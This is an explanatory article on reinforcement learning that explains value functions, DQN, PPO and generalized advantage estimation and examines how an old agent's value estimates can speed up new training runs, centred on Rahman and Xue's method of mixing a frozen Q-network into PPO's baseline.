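# Reusing a trained agent's value estimates in new reinforcement-learning runs

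## What is a value estimate, and what can a new agent take from an old one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many agents learn both how to act and how much reward to expect from each situation. This expected reward is called a value estimate. Learning it can take days or months of computing, and engineers often want to change the agent, the algorithm or the task long before they have made full use of it. They can then train a new agent from scratch or start it with the old agent's value estimate. A value estimate describes something narrower than it appears to, and whether it helps the new agent depends on what it describes.

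### Every value belongs to a policy and a task

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a next state s′. The dynamics of the task determine how likely each next state is after each action. A discount γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve randomness.

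The value function V gives the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a particular policy from there on:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything random in the policy and the dynamics. The Q-function covers the case in which the agent first takes some action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards:

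Q(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

As an example, an agent can move left or right along a corridor of five states, numbered 1 to 5. It receives a reward of 1 on entering state 5, where the episode ends, and no reward elsewhere. Moving left in state 1 leaves it where it is, and the discount is 0.9. The first four states then have the following values.

| State | Best policy (always right) | Random policy |
|---|---|---|
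| 1 | 0.729 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 |

Both columns are correct. An agent in state 4 is one step from the reward, but if it moves at random, it moves away half the time. The value of 0.71 accounts for the wandering that follows.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write V with two labels, one for the policy and one for the task. The task label covers both rewards and dynamics. If the reward in the corridor doubles, so does every value. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* that a change in dynamics confined to a few states can alter values everywhere, because a value sums over later rewards. Suppose that the step from state 4 to state 5 now fails half the time, leaving the agent in place, and the rest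 of the corridor stays the same. Walking right is still the best policy, but the optimal values fall to about 0.66, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.91, so the old estimate is wrong in all four states.

### What DQN and PPO learn

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which was trained on seven Atari games from the screen image alone. A DQN agent has a neural network, called the Q-network, that takes in the last four frames and outputs one number per available action. The agent has no separate policy; it usually takes the action with the highest number and sometimes moves at random to explore.

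The training aims at the Q-function of the best possible policy, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. DQN draws a step from a memory of past play, computes the right-hand side with an earlier copy of the network, and adjusts Q(s,a) to reduce the squared difference between the two. The difference itself is called the Bellman error. Using an estimate for a later state in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. Because the maximum uses the best next action, whatever the agent did at the time, DQN can keep learning from steps taken by earlier, worse versions of itself, which is called off-policy learning.

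In the corridor, a perfect DQN would output 0.9 for moving right in state 3 and 0.729 for moving left. Choosing the action with the larger output in each state reproduces the "best policy" column of the table. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that one learning rate would suit all the games. Their network therefore predicts clipped rewards rather than game points, which matters to anyone reusing it.

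*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which trains a policy directly. The agent has an actor, which outputs a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates V(s) for the actor's current policy. In each round the agent plays for a fixed number of steps, works out which actions turned out better or worse than expected, and shifts their probabilities accordingly. Clipping in the objective removes the incentive to push an action's probability outside a band around its old value, typically 0.8 to 1.2 times that value. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The critic learns by reducing its squared error. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026)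 proposes dropping the clipping but still describes PPO as an algorithm with a learned value function.

"Better than expected" has an exact meaning, the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

For the random policy in state 3 of the corridor, moving right has a Q-value of 0.64 and moving left 0.30, against a V of 0.47. The advantages are +0.17 and −0.17. PPO has no Q-function to read these from, so it estimates them from the steps it has just taken. The cheapest estimate is the one-step error:

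δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If V is exact for the current policy, δ equals the advantage on average. At the other extreme, the agent can wait for all the rewards of the episode, add them up with their discounts, and subtract V(sₜ). V then serves only as a baseline, a quantity that reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, covers the range between the two with a parameter λ (lambda). It is the work of Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, and the formula is

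Aₜ ≈ δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the observed return minus V(sₜ). Suppose the random agent walks from state 3 to 4 to 5 and its critic is exact. The one-step errors are 0.17 and 0.29. The estimated advantage of the first move is 0.17 with λ = 0, 0.43 with λ = 1, and 0.42 with λ = 0.95.

A critic that outputs 0 everywhere is a fair stand-in for an untrained network. If it replaces the exact critic and λ = 0, a move from state 3 has an estimated advantage of 0 in either direction. Only the final step into state 5 has a nonzero estimate, and credit reaches the earlier states one at a time as the critic learns. If an old agent's optimal values are used instead, a left move from state 3 has an estimated advantage of −0.171 in the first batch. A right move has an estimate of 0, although its true advantage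 for a random policy is +0.17. These estimates are wrong for the new agent because they are based on a policy it does not yet have, but they rank the two moves correctly.

How much such errors matter depends on λ. Schulman and colleagues show that with λ = 1 the estimate introduces no bias however poor V is, and that a smaller λ introduces bias only if V is inaccurate. They consider bias worse than noise, because more data averages out noise, but a biased estimate can lead the agent to a poor policy that is not even a local optimum, however much data it has.

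### Values compared with policies, data and features

A finished training run produces more than a value function. Zhu and colleagues list recorded trajectories, a model of the dynamics, the old policy and the old value function as things a new agent might use. An earlier survey, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), also lists higher-level items such as useful features and rules of thumb.

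An old policy specifies which action to take, but not how much the choice matters. In the corridor, "always move right" is still the best policy after the reward doubles or the last step becomes unreliable, while either change makes the old values wrong. But the policy doesn't show that moving left from state 3 lowers the expected return by 0.171 rather than 0.001. A Q-function also contains a policy, since the agent can take the action with the highest value. To get a policy from V, the agent must also know where each action leads.

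The form of the knowledge also limits which algorithms can use it. Taylor and Stone note that a transferred Q-function would probably require a new agent that learns by bootstrapping, as DQN does. Similarly, according to Zhu and colleagues, copying a policy's action probabilities may not suit DQN, which has no explicit policy to train. Reusing a Q-network in PPO therefore requires converting it into something that PPO's critic or baseline can use.

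In practice the categories overlap. *LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) addresses the difficulty of reusing policies trained for a fixed objective when requirements change. Given a library of old policies and a new composite objective, its system retrieves the relevant policies and combines their Q-values, without any new interaction with the environment. This kind of policy reuse therefore depends on values, and it performs worse on tasks where value has to propagate back over long sequences of steps.

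Recorded data has an advantage over both values and policies, because a record such as "in state 3, moved right, received 0, arrived in state 4" stays true whichever policy the next agent follows, as long as the task is the same. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a language model's improvement can be reproduced from recorded data alone. They saved every response that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produced over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Then they trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate those responses in their original order, both right and wrong, without any rewards. Across four benchmarks, the copy's scores stayed within about one percentage point of the original run's, on average over training. On a set of logic puzzles, imitating only the last batch, 0.1%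 of the responses, cut the gap to the final model from 71.9 points to 0.9.

Repeating the original reinforcement-learning updates on the same saved responses made accuracy on one mathematics test rise at first and then fall almost to zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues trace this instability to the baseline, which was the old model's success rate on each problem and therefore a value estimate for the old model. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update while the model in training is the same as the model that wrote the responses. Once the two differ, the baseline term pushes the new model further from the old one, and the gap can grow with each update. The experiment is a good reason to keep the data. But imitation only brings a new model to the old one's level, and a researcher who wants to go beyond that, or who has changed the reward, still needs a way to judge which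 responses are better.

Copying a network's weights usually also copies its learned features, the patterns its inner layers detect. The simplest way to transfer everything at once is fine-tuning, in which the new agent starts as a copy of the old network and keeps training. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes fine-tuning an old policy or value function as a naive but widely adopted method. Fine-tuning requires the new agent to use the old network's architecture. An old value estimate kept fixed and separate from the new agent doesn't impose this restriction, as long as it can accept the new task's states as input.

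### Reuse as the normal way of working

Most published research in the field trains each agent from scratch. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) propose instead building each new agent on the weights, policies or data from earlier runs, and training from scratch only for the first attempt at a new problem. They call this "reincarnating". In *Beyond Tabula Rasa*, a shorter account for general readers, Agarwal and Schwarzer (2022) stress that it applies even when the environment is unchanged and only the agent's design is different.

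They argue mainly that training from scratch takes too much computing time and money. The standard Atari comparison, with five runs on each of more than 50 games, takes over 1,000 days of GPU time. They estimate that replicating AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft, would cost several million dollars. Few groups can afford that once, let alone after every design change.

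Large projects had come to the same conclusion out of necessity. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, trained with PPO over ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team kept changing the network, the observations and the rewards during that time, while the game's publisher kept changing the game. The team began training on one new version of the game eight days before the championship match. More than twenty times, the team used "surgery" to convert the old network into one that fitted the new setup and played equally well, and then resumed training. The network held both the policy and the critic, but in the simplest case the formal requirement was only that the policy give the same action probabilities as before.

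Training a fresh agent on the finished design later took the team only about 20% of the computing they had used to reach that design through surgery. This comparison makes restarting look more efficient than it would have been, since nobody had the finished design at the beginning. Twenty restarts of that size would have used about four times the computing of the entire project.

The proposal has drawbacks, several of which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. A result that depends on an old agent is hard to reproduce from scratch, and two methods can be compared fairly only if both start from the same old agent. The old agent's score is also an incomplete guide to its usefulness, since two old agents with similar scores, obtained in different ways, produced new agents of different quality. A new agent may also inherit an old one's undesirable traits. Their experiments mostly pass a policy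 to a value-based agent, using a method they named QDagger, so the experiments test the general idea more directly than they test the reuse of value functions.

### How to tell whether reuse helped

Researchers call the old agent's task the source task and the new agent's task the target task. They always compare the new agent with one that learned the target task from scratch. If the new agent learns more slowly or ends up performing worse, they call this negative transfer. Three measures of transfer are common, and Taylor and Stone criticize each one.

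- Jumpstart is the gain in performance at the very beginning, before any learning on the target task. It therefore leaves out the learning itself.
- Time to threshold is how long the agent takes to reach a chosen score. The answer depends on the score, and the choice can be arbitrary.
- Final performance, or asymptotic performance, is the level at which learning settles. It can be hard to tell when that has happened, and two agents may reach the same level after very different amounts of training.

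Rusu and colleagues compared their Atari agents' scores after a fixed number of training steps, so they didn't have to wait for convergence. The fine-tuned agents got 10 million steps and the agents trained from scratch got 200 million. Others use the total reward over all of training. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures, because one method can beat another on some measures and lose on others.

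The choice of measure matters more than usual for value estimates. A Q-network copied into a new DQN agent can produce a jumpstart, because the agent uses its estimates to choose actions from the start. If the same network is used as PPO's critic, the actor still begins with random moves, so there is no jumpstart and any benefit has to appear later, as a shorter time to some threshold.

Whether reuse saves training can depend on whether the old agent's training is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes "weak" transfer, which leaves that training out, from "strong" transfer, which adds it to the new agent's total. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' Atari experiments, the old agent had trained for 400 million frames, and a new agent that drew on it passed its score within 10 million. That is a fortyfold saving under weak transfer, but under strong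 transfer the total is 410 million frames, slightly more than a single run from scratch. Reuse saves frames only once a second new agent is trained, when the total is 420 million against roughly 800 million for two runs from scratch.

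## How can a DQN agent's Q-network speed up PPO?

When PPO starts from scratch, its critic's outputs are close to arbitrary, and the actor learns from poor advantage estimates until the critic improves. A DQN agent that has mastered the same task already has a network that predicts returns. PPO cannot use that network directly, because it outputs one value per action and predicts the returns of the best policy, while PPO needs one value per state for its current policy.

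Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation*, proposed converting a DQN agent's Q-network for use in PPO, hoping to reduce the number of environment steps PPO needs. DQN needs fewer steps than PPO because it learns from stored experience, but it runs slowly because it takes those steps more or less one at a time. PPO discards its data after each update, but it runs faster because it can collect new data from many copies of the environment at once.

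### From Q-values to a baseline

The conversion starts by averaging the old Q-values over the new agent's own action probabilities:

V_prior(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here π is the new agent's current policy and Q is the frozen DQN network. If the network outputs 10 for moving left and 20 for moving right, and the new agent moves right 75% of the time, V_prior is 17.5. V_prior changes during training because the new policy changes, even though the Q-network doesn't.

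PPO still trains a critic of its own, V_new. The method mixes the two estimates with a weight w between 0 and 1:

b(s) = (1 − w) V_new(s) + w V_prior(s)

PPO then uses b as its baseline. The weight on V_prior usually falls during training until only the new critic is left. If the old agent had a value function instead of a Q-function, no averaging is needed and V_prior is the old V. Rahman and Xue use this version for robots with continuous actions, where the sum over actions would become an integral that is often intractable.

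The old network's outputs must also be on the same scale as the new agent's returns. A Q-network trained on clipped rewards is a sensible baseline only for a run that clips and discounts rewards the same way.

Averaging the old Q-function over the current policy does not give the current policy's value function. For example, suppose that in the five-state corridor the old Q-function is perfect and the new agent still moves at random.

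| State | Old Q averaged over the random policy | True value of the random policy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.275 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.733 | 0.336 | 0.397 |
| 3 | 0.815 | 0.472 | 0.343 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 0.712 | 0.193 |

In state 3, the old Q-values of 0.9 and 0.729 average to about 0.81, but the state is worth only 0.47 under the random policy. The average is the value of making one random move and then playing perfectly. The error shrinks as the new agent improves. For a policy that moves right 90% of the time, weighting the Q-values by the policy's probabilities gives 0.88 in state 3, against a true value of 0.86.

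### Why a wrong baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Rahman and Xue can tolerate such errors because of a standard result about policy gradients. A policy-gradient method updates the actor's weights in the direction

∇log π(a|s) × (R − b(s))

where R is the return after taking action a, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that most increases the log-probability of that action. The baseline's contribution, averaged over the actions the policy might take, is b(s) times

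Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The last two hold because probabilities add up to 1, so changing the weights doesn't change their sum. The argument needs b(s) to be the same whichever action the agent takes. V_prior involves the probabilities of all the actions, but it meets this condition because it doesn't depend on which action the agent drew. The program must still treat b as a constant and not differentiate through the probabilities inside it.

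In the corridor, changing the baseline leaves the average update the same. If a single parameter raises the probability of moving right in state 3, and the agent currently chooses each direction half the time, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for a right move and −0.5 for a left move. The average returns are 0.64 for right and 0.30 for left. With no baseline, right moves push the parameter up by 0.32 and left moves push it down by 0.15, for an average of +0.085. With the exact value of 0.47 as the baseline, both moves push it up by 0.085. With the old agent's value of 0.81 as the baseline, right moves push it down by 0.087 and left moves push it up by 0.256, which again averages +0.085.

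So a badly wrong old estimate can change the noise around the average update, but not the average itself. Rahman and Xue expect the benefit to come from this effect on the noise.

### Where the proof stops

The proof concerns a baseline that PPO subtracts from the complete observed return, which is how Rahman and Xue write their update. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents that the official PPO code instead computes advantages with GAE from rollouts, which are fixed-length stretches of play. GAE uses value estimates both as a baseline for the current state and as forecasts for later states, which depend on the action.

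A short derivation separates the two. Write b(s) = V(s) + e(s), where V is the exact value of the current policy and e is the error. The one-step error at time t becomes

δₜ(b) = δₜ(V) + γe(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ)

GAE adds up these one-step errors with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on. Each later state's error then occurs twice, once with weight γ(γλ)^l and once with weight −(γλ)^(l+1). Collecting terms gives

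Aₜ(b) = Aₜ(V) − e(sₜ) + γ(1−λ) Σ (γλ)^l e(sₜ₊ₗ₊₁)

with the sum running over l = 0, 1, 2 and onwards. The −e(sₜ) term depends only on the current state, so the proof covers it and it is harmless on average. The sum depends on where the action led. It vanishes at λ = 1 and in general biases the update at any smaller λ.

With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the next state's error has a weight of 0.0495, and each later weight is 0.9405 times the one before. The weights add up to 0.83, and the first eleven states account for about half of that. If the old estimate is 10 points too high in every state, every action's advantage changes by −10 + 8.3 = −1.7. This does no harm on average because the change is the same for all actions.

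Errors that vary between states can make an action look better than it is, and they do the most harm when they persist along the path that follows the action. For example, if one action leads to states where the old estimate is 10 points too high for the next 20 steps, while the alternative leads to states where it is accurate, the error raises the first action's estimated advantage by 5.9 points. If the overestimate lasts for only one step, the increase is 0.5 points.

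Even a constant error is safe only while the episode continues. There are no later states to value after an episode ends, so an action that ends it gets the −10 without the +8.3. An old estimate that is too high everywhere therefore makes ending the episode look worse than it is. In a task such as landing a spacecraft, where success ends the episode, this bias discourages the agent from landing.

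Setting λ to 1 removes the bias completely only if the rollout runs to the end of the episode. For rollouts that stop mid-episode, *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) derives the same formula with an extra term for the error at the last state. At λ = 1, this error has weight γⁿ, where n is the number of steps left in the rollout. In a 128-step rollout with γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.28 for the first step and 0.99 for the final step.

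The proof also doesn't cover PPO's clipping. Whether clipping cancels a sample's contribution depends on the sign of its advantage, which the baseline can change. This matters only after the first update on each batch, because until then the policy hasn't changed and clipping has no effect.

Rahman and Xue don't specify whether b enters GAE or which λ they used. They say their code follows the defaults of CleanRL, a library of reinforcement-learning programs, unless stated otherwise. There are at least two plausible implementations. One computes GAE with the new critic alone, then replaces V_new(s) with b(s) in the subtraction. The old estimate then adds no bias, although the new critic's own errors still do. The other uses b everywhere PPO would have used the critic, so the old estimate's errors enter through the sum above. With w = 0.9, mixing reduces those errors by only a tenth.

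The paper also doesn't specify how V_new is trained alongside b. In the official PPO code, according to the ICLR Blog Track post, the critic's training target is the advantage plus the value estimate. If b is the value estimate used both to compute the advantage and to form the target, the target contains the same sum of later errors. With the settings above, a constant error of 10 points in b raises the new critic's target by 8.3, as long as episodes don't end. The new critic would then learn much of the old estimate's error, and some of that error would remain after the old network is removed.

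### How much critic errors can cost PPO

Liu and colleagues measured how errors of this kind can affect PPO at λ = 0.95, although their study wasn't about reuse. They trained one policy on many variants of a task at once. A critic that cannot tell the variants apart learns roughly the average of their values, which is too low for the easy variants and too high for the hard ones. To correct this, they told the critic, but not the policy, which variant it was evaluating.

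The first experiment used CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. Gravity was 10 in one variant and 50 in the other, and neither the agent nor the ordinary critic could observe it. Over 20 runs, agents trained with the informed critic reached returns near 200, while those trained with the ordinary critic had lower and more variable returns. When both variants had the same gravity, the extra information made no systematic difference. A critic that could learn only one constant correction per variant recovered part of the lost return, so the rest of the error must have varied from state to state.

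The gap persisted on larger tasks. On BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground, the average return on unseen terrain was 90.7 with the ordinary critic and 155.6 or 190.4 with an informed critic, depending on its design. Making the critics about five times larger didn't close the gap. On the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, the informed critics raised the aggregate score on unseen levels by 21% and 41%.

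An old Q-network won't necessarily harm PPO as much as the critic errors in these experiments, which lasted for the whole of training. An old network's errors shrink if the new policy comes to resemble the old one, and weaning PPO off the network removes their source. But the results show that critic errors can harm PPO even though baselines don't bias the policy gradient.

### The four experiments

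Rahman and Xue tested their method in four settings and compared it each time with the same algorithm trained from scratch. On the tasks with continuous actions, they replaced PPO with robust policy optimization (RPO), a variant they had introduced in *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). RPO perturbs the distribution of actions so that the agent keeps exploring.

| Old agent's task | New agent's task | Old estimate | Weight w | Runs |
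|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, BeamRider or Breakout | The same | DQN's Q-network | 0.9 throughout | 10, 4 and 5 |
| LunarLander without wind | LunarLander with wind | DQN's Q-network | 0.5, falling by 0.1 every million steps | 10 |
| Walker: stand | Walker: run | Value function | 0.5, falling by 0.1 every million steps | 10 |
| Walker: stand | The same | Value function | 0.5 at first, with a weaning interval of a million steps | 10 |

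#### The same task with a different algorithm

In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines, and an average score of 200 counts as solving the task. PPO reached 200 quickly with the old Q-network, while PPO from scratch had not reached it on average after 8 million steps.

In the Atari game BeamRider, the two agents scored about the same for roughly 2.5 million steps. Then the one with the old Q-network took the lead and reached about 4,500 points, while the one trained from scratch reached just over 2,000. In Breakout, the lead appeared after about 5 million steps and was smaller. Rahman and Xue suggest that the actor's image-processing network needs some training before it can choose meaningful actions, which would explain the slow start. They also suggest that the result was better in BeamRider because the Q-network was better.

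The doubling in BeamRider is the paper's most striking result, and it comes from four runs. The baseline PPO score is ordinary for CleanRL, whose documentation reports about 2,131 on this game. Other PPO implementations score considerably higher without an old Q-network. The ICLR Blog Track post lists published results of about 2,630 for the final official code, about 3,400 for Stable-Baselines3 and 4,480 for RLlib, though the last two come from single runs and RLlib's used 25 million steps. The comparison within CleanRL is still a fair test of the old Q-network because everything else stayed the same, but implementation choices can also produce a gain of this size.

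DQN itself scored higher than either PPO agent in all three environments after 10 million steps, but it took almost ten times as long to run as PPO. Part of PPO's speed came from EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game in parallel and cut a 10-million-step PPO run from 8 hours to 1.5. The old Q-network was trained on a different implementation of the same games, but it still worked in EnvPool.

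The paper's comparison doesn't count the old agent's training. Someone who wants one good BeamRider player can use the DQN agent, which already exists and is better than the PPO agent it helps to train. Reusing the Q-network becomes worthwhile when many fast PPO runs share it, for instance while a team tries out different actor designs. Because w stayed at 0.9, these PPO agents also depended on the old network throughout training, although the finished actor can play without it.

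#### The same craft in wind

In the second setting, Rahman and Xue reused the Q-network of a DQN agent trained in calm air for a PPO agent that had to land in wind. This agent and a PPO agent trained from scratch both scored lower than in calm air, but the agent with the reused network scored much higher on average. Over the first 4 million steps, it also did better than the DQN agent had over the same period in calm air, though Rahman and Xue warn that this comparison isn't direct because the environments differ.

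The wind experiment supports the conclusion that a value function from slightly different dynamics can still help when its weight starts at 0.5 and reaches zero after about 5 million steps. The paper goes further and suggests that a well-learned value function, unlike recorded data, can be unaffected by changes in dynamics. That claim is too strong, because one unreliable step in the corridor made the old values wrong in every state.

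#### From standing to running

The third experiment changed the reward but not the dynamics. The old agent had learned to make a simulated two-legged walker stand, and the new agent had to learn to make it run. The old agent's value function gave the new agent a small advantage, which was consistent throughout training and remained after the old estimate's weight had reached zero at about 5 million steps. A walker that has fallen over cannot run, so the old value estimates were still partly correct for the new task. Rahman and Xue expect closely related tasks to benefit more, but this is their only test of a changed reward.

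#### Running the same experiment again

In the last setting, the task and algorithm both stayed the same. The agent with the old value function passed 800 points on walker stand within 2 million steps. The paper is inconsistent about the agent trained from scratch. According to the introduction, it needed 8 million steps to reach the same score, but according to the results section, it had still not reached 800 by then. Either way, reusing the value function reduced the number of new steps needed by at least a factor of four.

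Rahman and Xue have in mind runs that end in a power failure or lose their logs. The saved files would often still include the old policy, and resuming from it would be simpler. The experiment is more useful for measuring how much an untrained critic can slow training when the task has not changed.

#### Only good sources

In every setting, the old estimate came from the best of several training runs, while the new agents' scores are averages over all their runs. Someone with a single old agent of average quality would probably benefit less. Rahman and Xue say that a bad Q-network could make the new agent worse, and they recommend tuning w to the task and to the quality of the network. They didn't test a bad one, so the experiments provide little evidence about how quickly the benefit turns into harm as the source gets worse, or whether a smaller w would prevent it.

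### Lower variance or bootstrapping?

Rahman and Xue attribute their gains to less noise in the updates, but they don't report measurements of that noise. If GAE uses b, the gains could instead come from bootstrapping on the values of a better policy, which give the new agent information about which states are worth reaching.

Lower noise is a plausible explanation in general. When Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand up from the floor, it learned better with a value function than without one, and about equally well with λ = 0.96 and λ = 1. At λ = 1, a value function does almost nothing except reduce noise, so noise reduction could account for nearly all of the benefit on that task.

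An old agent's values are a less obvious way to reduce noise, because they describe a different policy. In the corridor, when the agent is equally likely to move in either direction, the exact value is the least noisy baseline, and an error in the baseline adds noise in proportion to the square of the error. The old Q-function is therefore worse than no baseline in states 1 and 2, where its errors of 0.418 and 0.397 exceed the true values of 0.275 and 0.336, but better than none in states 3 and 4. It becomes a good baseline once the new agent plays almost as well as the old one, which might explain why the gains on Atari came late. But by then an ordinary critic has also had millions of steps to learn, and the old network helps only if it is better than that critic.

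Less noisy updates also don't always make learning faster. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions and two equally likely environments, in which the same action is best in both. They compared the baseline that minimizes the variance of the update with one equal to the current policy's value in each environment. At the start, the variance was 0.0423 with the minimum-variance baseline and 0.0472 with the value baseline. After 1,000 updates, agents using the minimum-variance baseline chose the best action with an average probability of 0.978, against 0.9998 for those using the value baseline. In 2.2% of the minimum-variance runs, the second-best action was still the most likely choice.

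The reason is that an agent learns from the actions it samples and never takes the average step. In one of the two environments, the minimum-variance baseline was 0.704 and the second-best action gave a reward of 0.8, so each time the agent tried that action, it became more likely to try it again. With the ordinary value of 0.820 as the baseline, trying the same action made the agent less likely to repeat it. An old agent's values are high, and in the corridor they make nearly every action a new agent takes look worse than expected. That could keep the new agent from settling too early on a mediocre policy, but it could also discourage good moves for a while, as with the right moves in state 3. The calculations for small problems don't show which effect is larger in Atari games.

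The case for bootstrapping is strongest when rewards come late. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away should count for 37% of its size. GAE with λ = 0.95 and a critic that outputs zero everywhere gives it a weight of only 0.2%, because the weight shrinks by a factor of γλ = 0.9405 per step. Schulman and colleagues describe γλ as a steeper discount that cuts off the noise from rewards much more than 1/(1 − γλ) steps away, which is about 17 steps here. An accurate critic compensates by predicting the later rewards. An untrained critic can't do this, but an old estimate can from the first batch. This should help early in tasks like LunarLander, where the outcome of a landing is known only after a long descent, and Rahman and Xue saw a quick gain there.

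The old estimate helps less in the corridor, where rewards arrive soon. The table gives the average difference between the estimated advantages of moving right and moving left in state 3, for an agent that still moves at random. The true difference is 0.34.

| λ | Critic that outputs zero | Old Q-function averaged over the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

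At λ = 0, only the old Q-function distinguishes the two moves. At λ = 0.95, the observed rewards already indicate which move to favor, and the old estimate slightly weakens that signal because its errors are larger on the left side of the corridor.

In *Distilling Policy Distillation*, Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019) examined the extreme case, in which a new agent (the student) judges each action by the immediate reward plus the old agent's (the teacher's) value of the next state. They prove that in a task with finitely many states, and with exact teacher values, the student ends up at least as good as the teacher. Intuitively, the student looks for the action that would be best if the teacher took over afterwards, and doing this in every state can't make the policy worse than the teacher's.

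But that student no longer maximizes its own return. It may stop improving once it has made the best one-step corrections to the teacher, even if a much better policy exists. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random grid worlds, with a teacher whose preferred action they had changed in a quarter of the states. Students that only copied the teacher's policy levelled off at 2 to 4 points, while the teacher scored about 7. Bootstrapping from the teacher's values worked better than copying. Replacing those values with zeros gave very poor results, because the student then learned only from its next reward.

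Rahman and Xue's Atari results can't show whether such a ceiling exists. Their DQN agents outscored the new PPO agents, so moving towards the old agent's level was an improvement under either explanation. The ceiling would also be weaker at λ = 0.95 than in the extreme case, because the agent then learns mostly from observed reward. In the experiments with weaning, the ceiling disappears once w reaches zero. With w fixed at 0.9 it would remain, and a PPO agent might stop improving if it ever outscored the old agent.

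A direct test would need just two PPO agents with the same Q-network and the same w. One would use the old estimate only in the final subtraction, and the other would use it throughout GAE. If the first learned as fast as the second, lower noise would be the better explanation. Rahman and Xue report no such comparison.

The distinction matters most when the old agent is bad. Czarnecki and colleagues also built a corridor with a reward of +1 at the right end and −1 at the left, and gave the student a teacher that always walked left and had a deliberately misleading value function. Bootstrapping from those values failed, and so did every method that copied the teacher's policy. The student still learned to walk right when the same values were added to its rewards in a form that cancels out over an episode.

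## In what other ways can an old value function enter a new run?

Rahman and Xue kept the old network frozen and mixed its output into PPO's baseline. An engineer can instead copy the old network's weights into the new agent, use values from many earlier tasks as the new agent's starting estimates, or add the old values to the rewards.

### Copying the weights and training on

When an engineer fine-tunes a DQN agent, the copied network supplies the estimates of later states used in the training targets. It also chooses the actions, so it determines what data the new agent collects. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* describes this as exploration biased by experience from the source task.

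Agarwal and colleagues used fine-tuning to improve Atari agents that had trained for 200 million frames with DQN's original settings. They replaced the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, with a newer one, Adam. They also lowered the learning rate and computed each training target from three observed rewards instead of one before bootstrapping. After 20 million more frames, or 220 million in total, the agents matched DQN agents trained from scratch with Adam for 400 million. Fine-tuning took a few hours on one GPU, compared with a week for training from scratch.

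The learning rate explains part of this gain. Fine-tuning at the old rate did not improve the score, while one million frames at a lower rate raised the aggregate score over ten games by 50%. For agents that had used Adam all along, the increase was 25%. The old agents can't have learned much about the games in so few frames. More likely, their learning rate had been too high for the estimates to settle, and a run from scratch might show the same jump if it lowered its rate near the end.

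Agarwal and colleagues got diminishing returns from fine-tuning the same agents for longer. They attribute this to having to keep the small image network and the DQN algorithm. A much deeper network with a better algorithm, trained from scratch, overtook the fine-tuned agents within 25 million frames. On a simulated running humanoid, an actor-critic agent had almost stopped improving after 10 million steps, and training it past 15 million made it worse.

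Copying an old agent's weights can still transfer more than training a new agent on its policy. In another of their tasks, an agent steered a simulated stratospheric balloon by changing altitude to catch different winds. The old agent had trained for 40 days over a wider region than the new task covered. Two agents with new architectures learned from its policy. One outperformed the old agent, but fine-tuning the old agent worked better than either.

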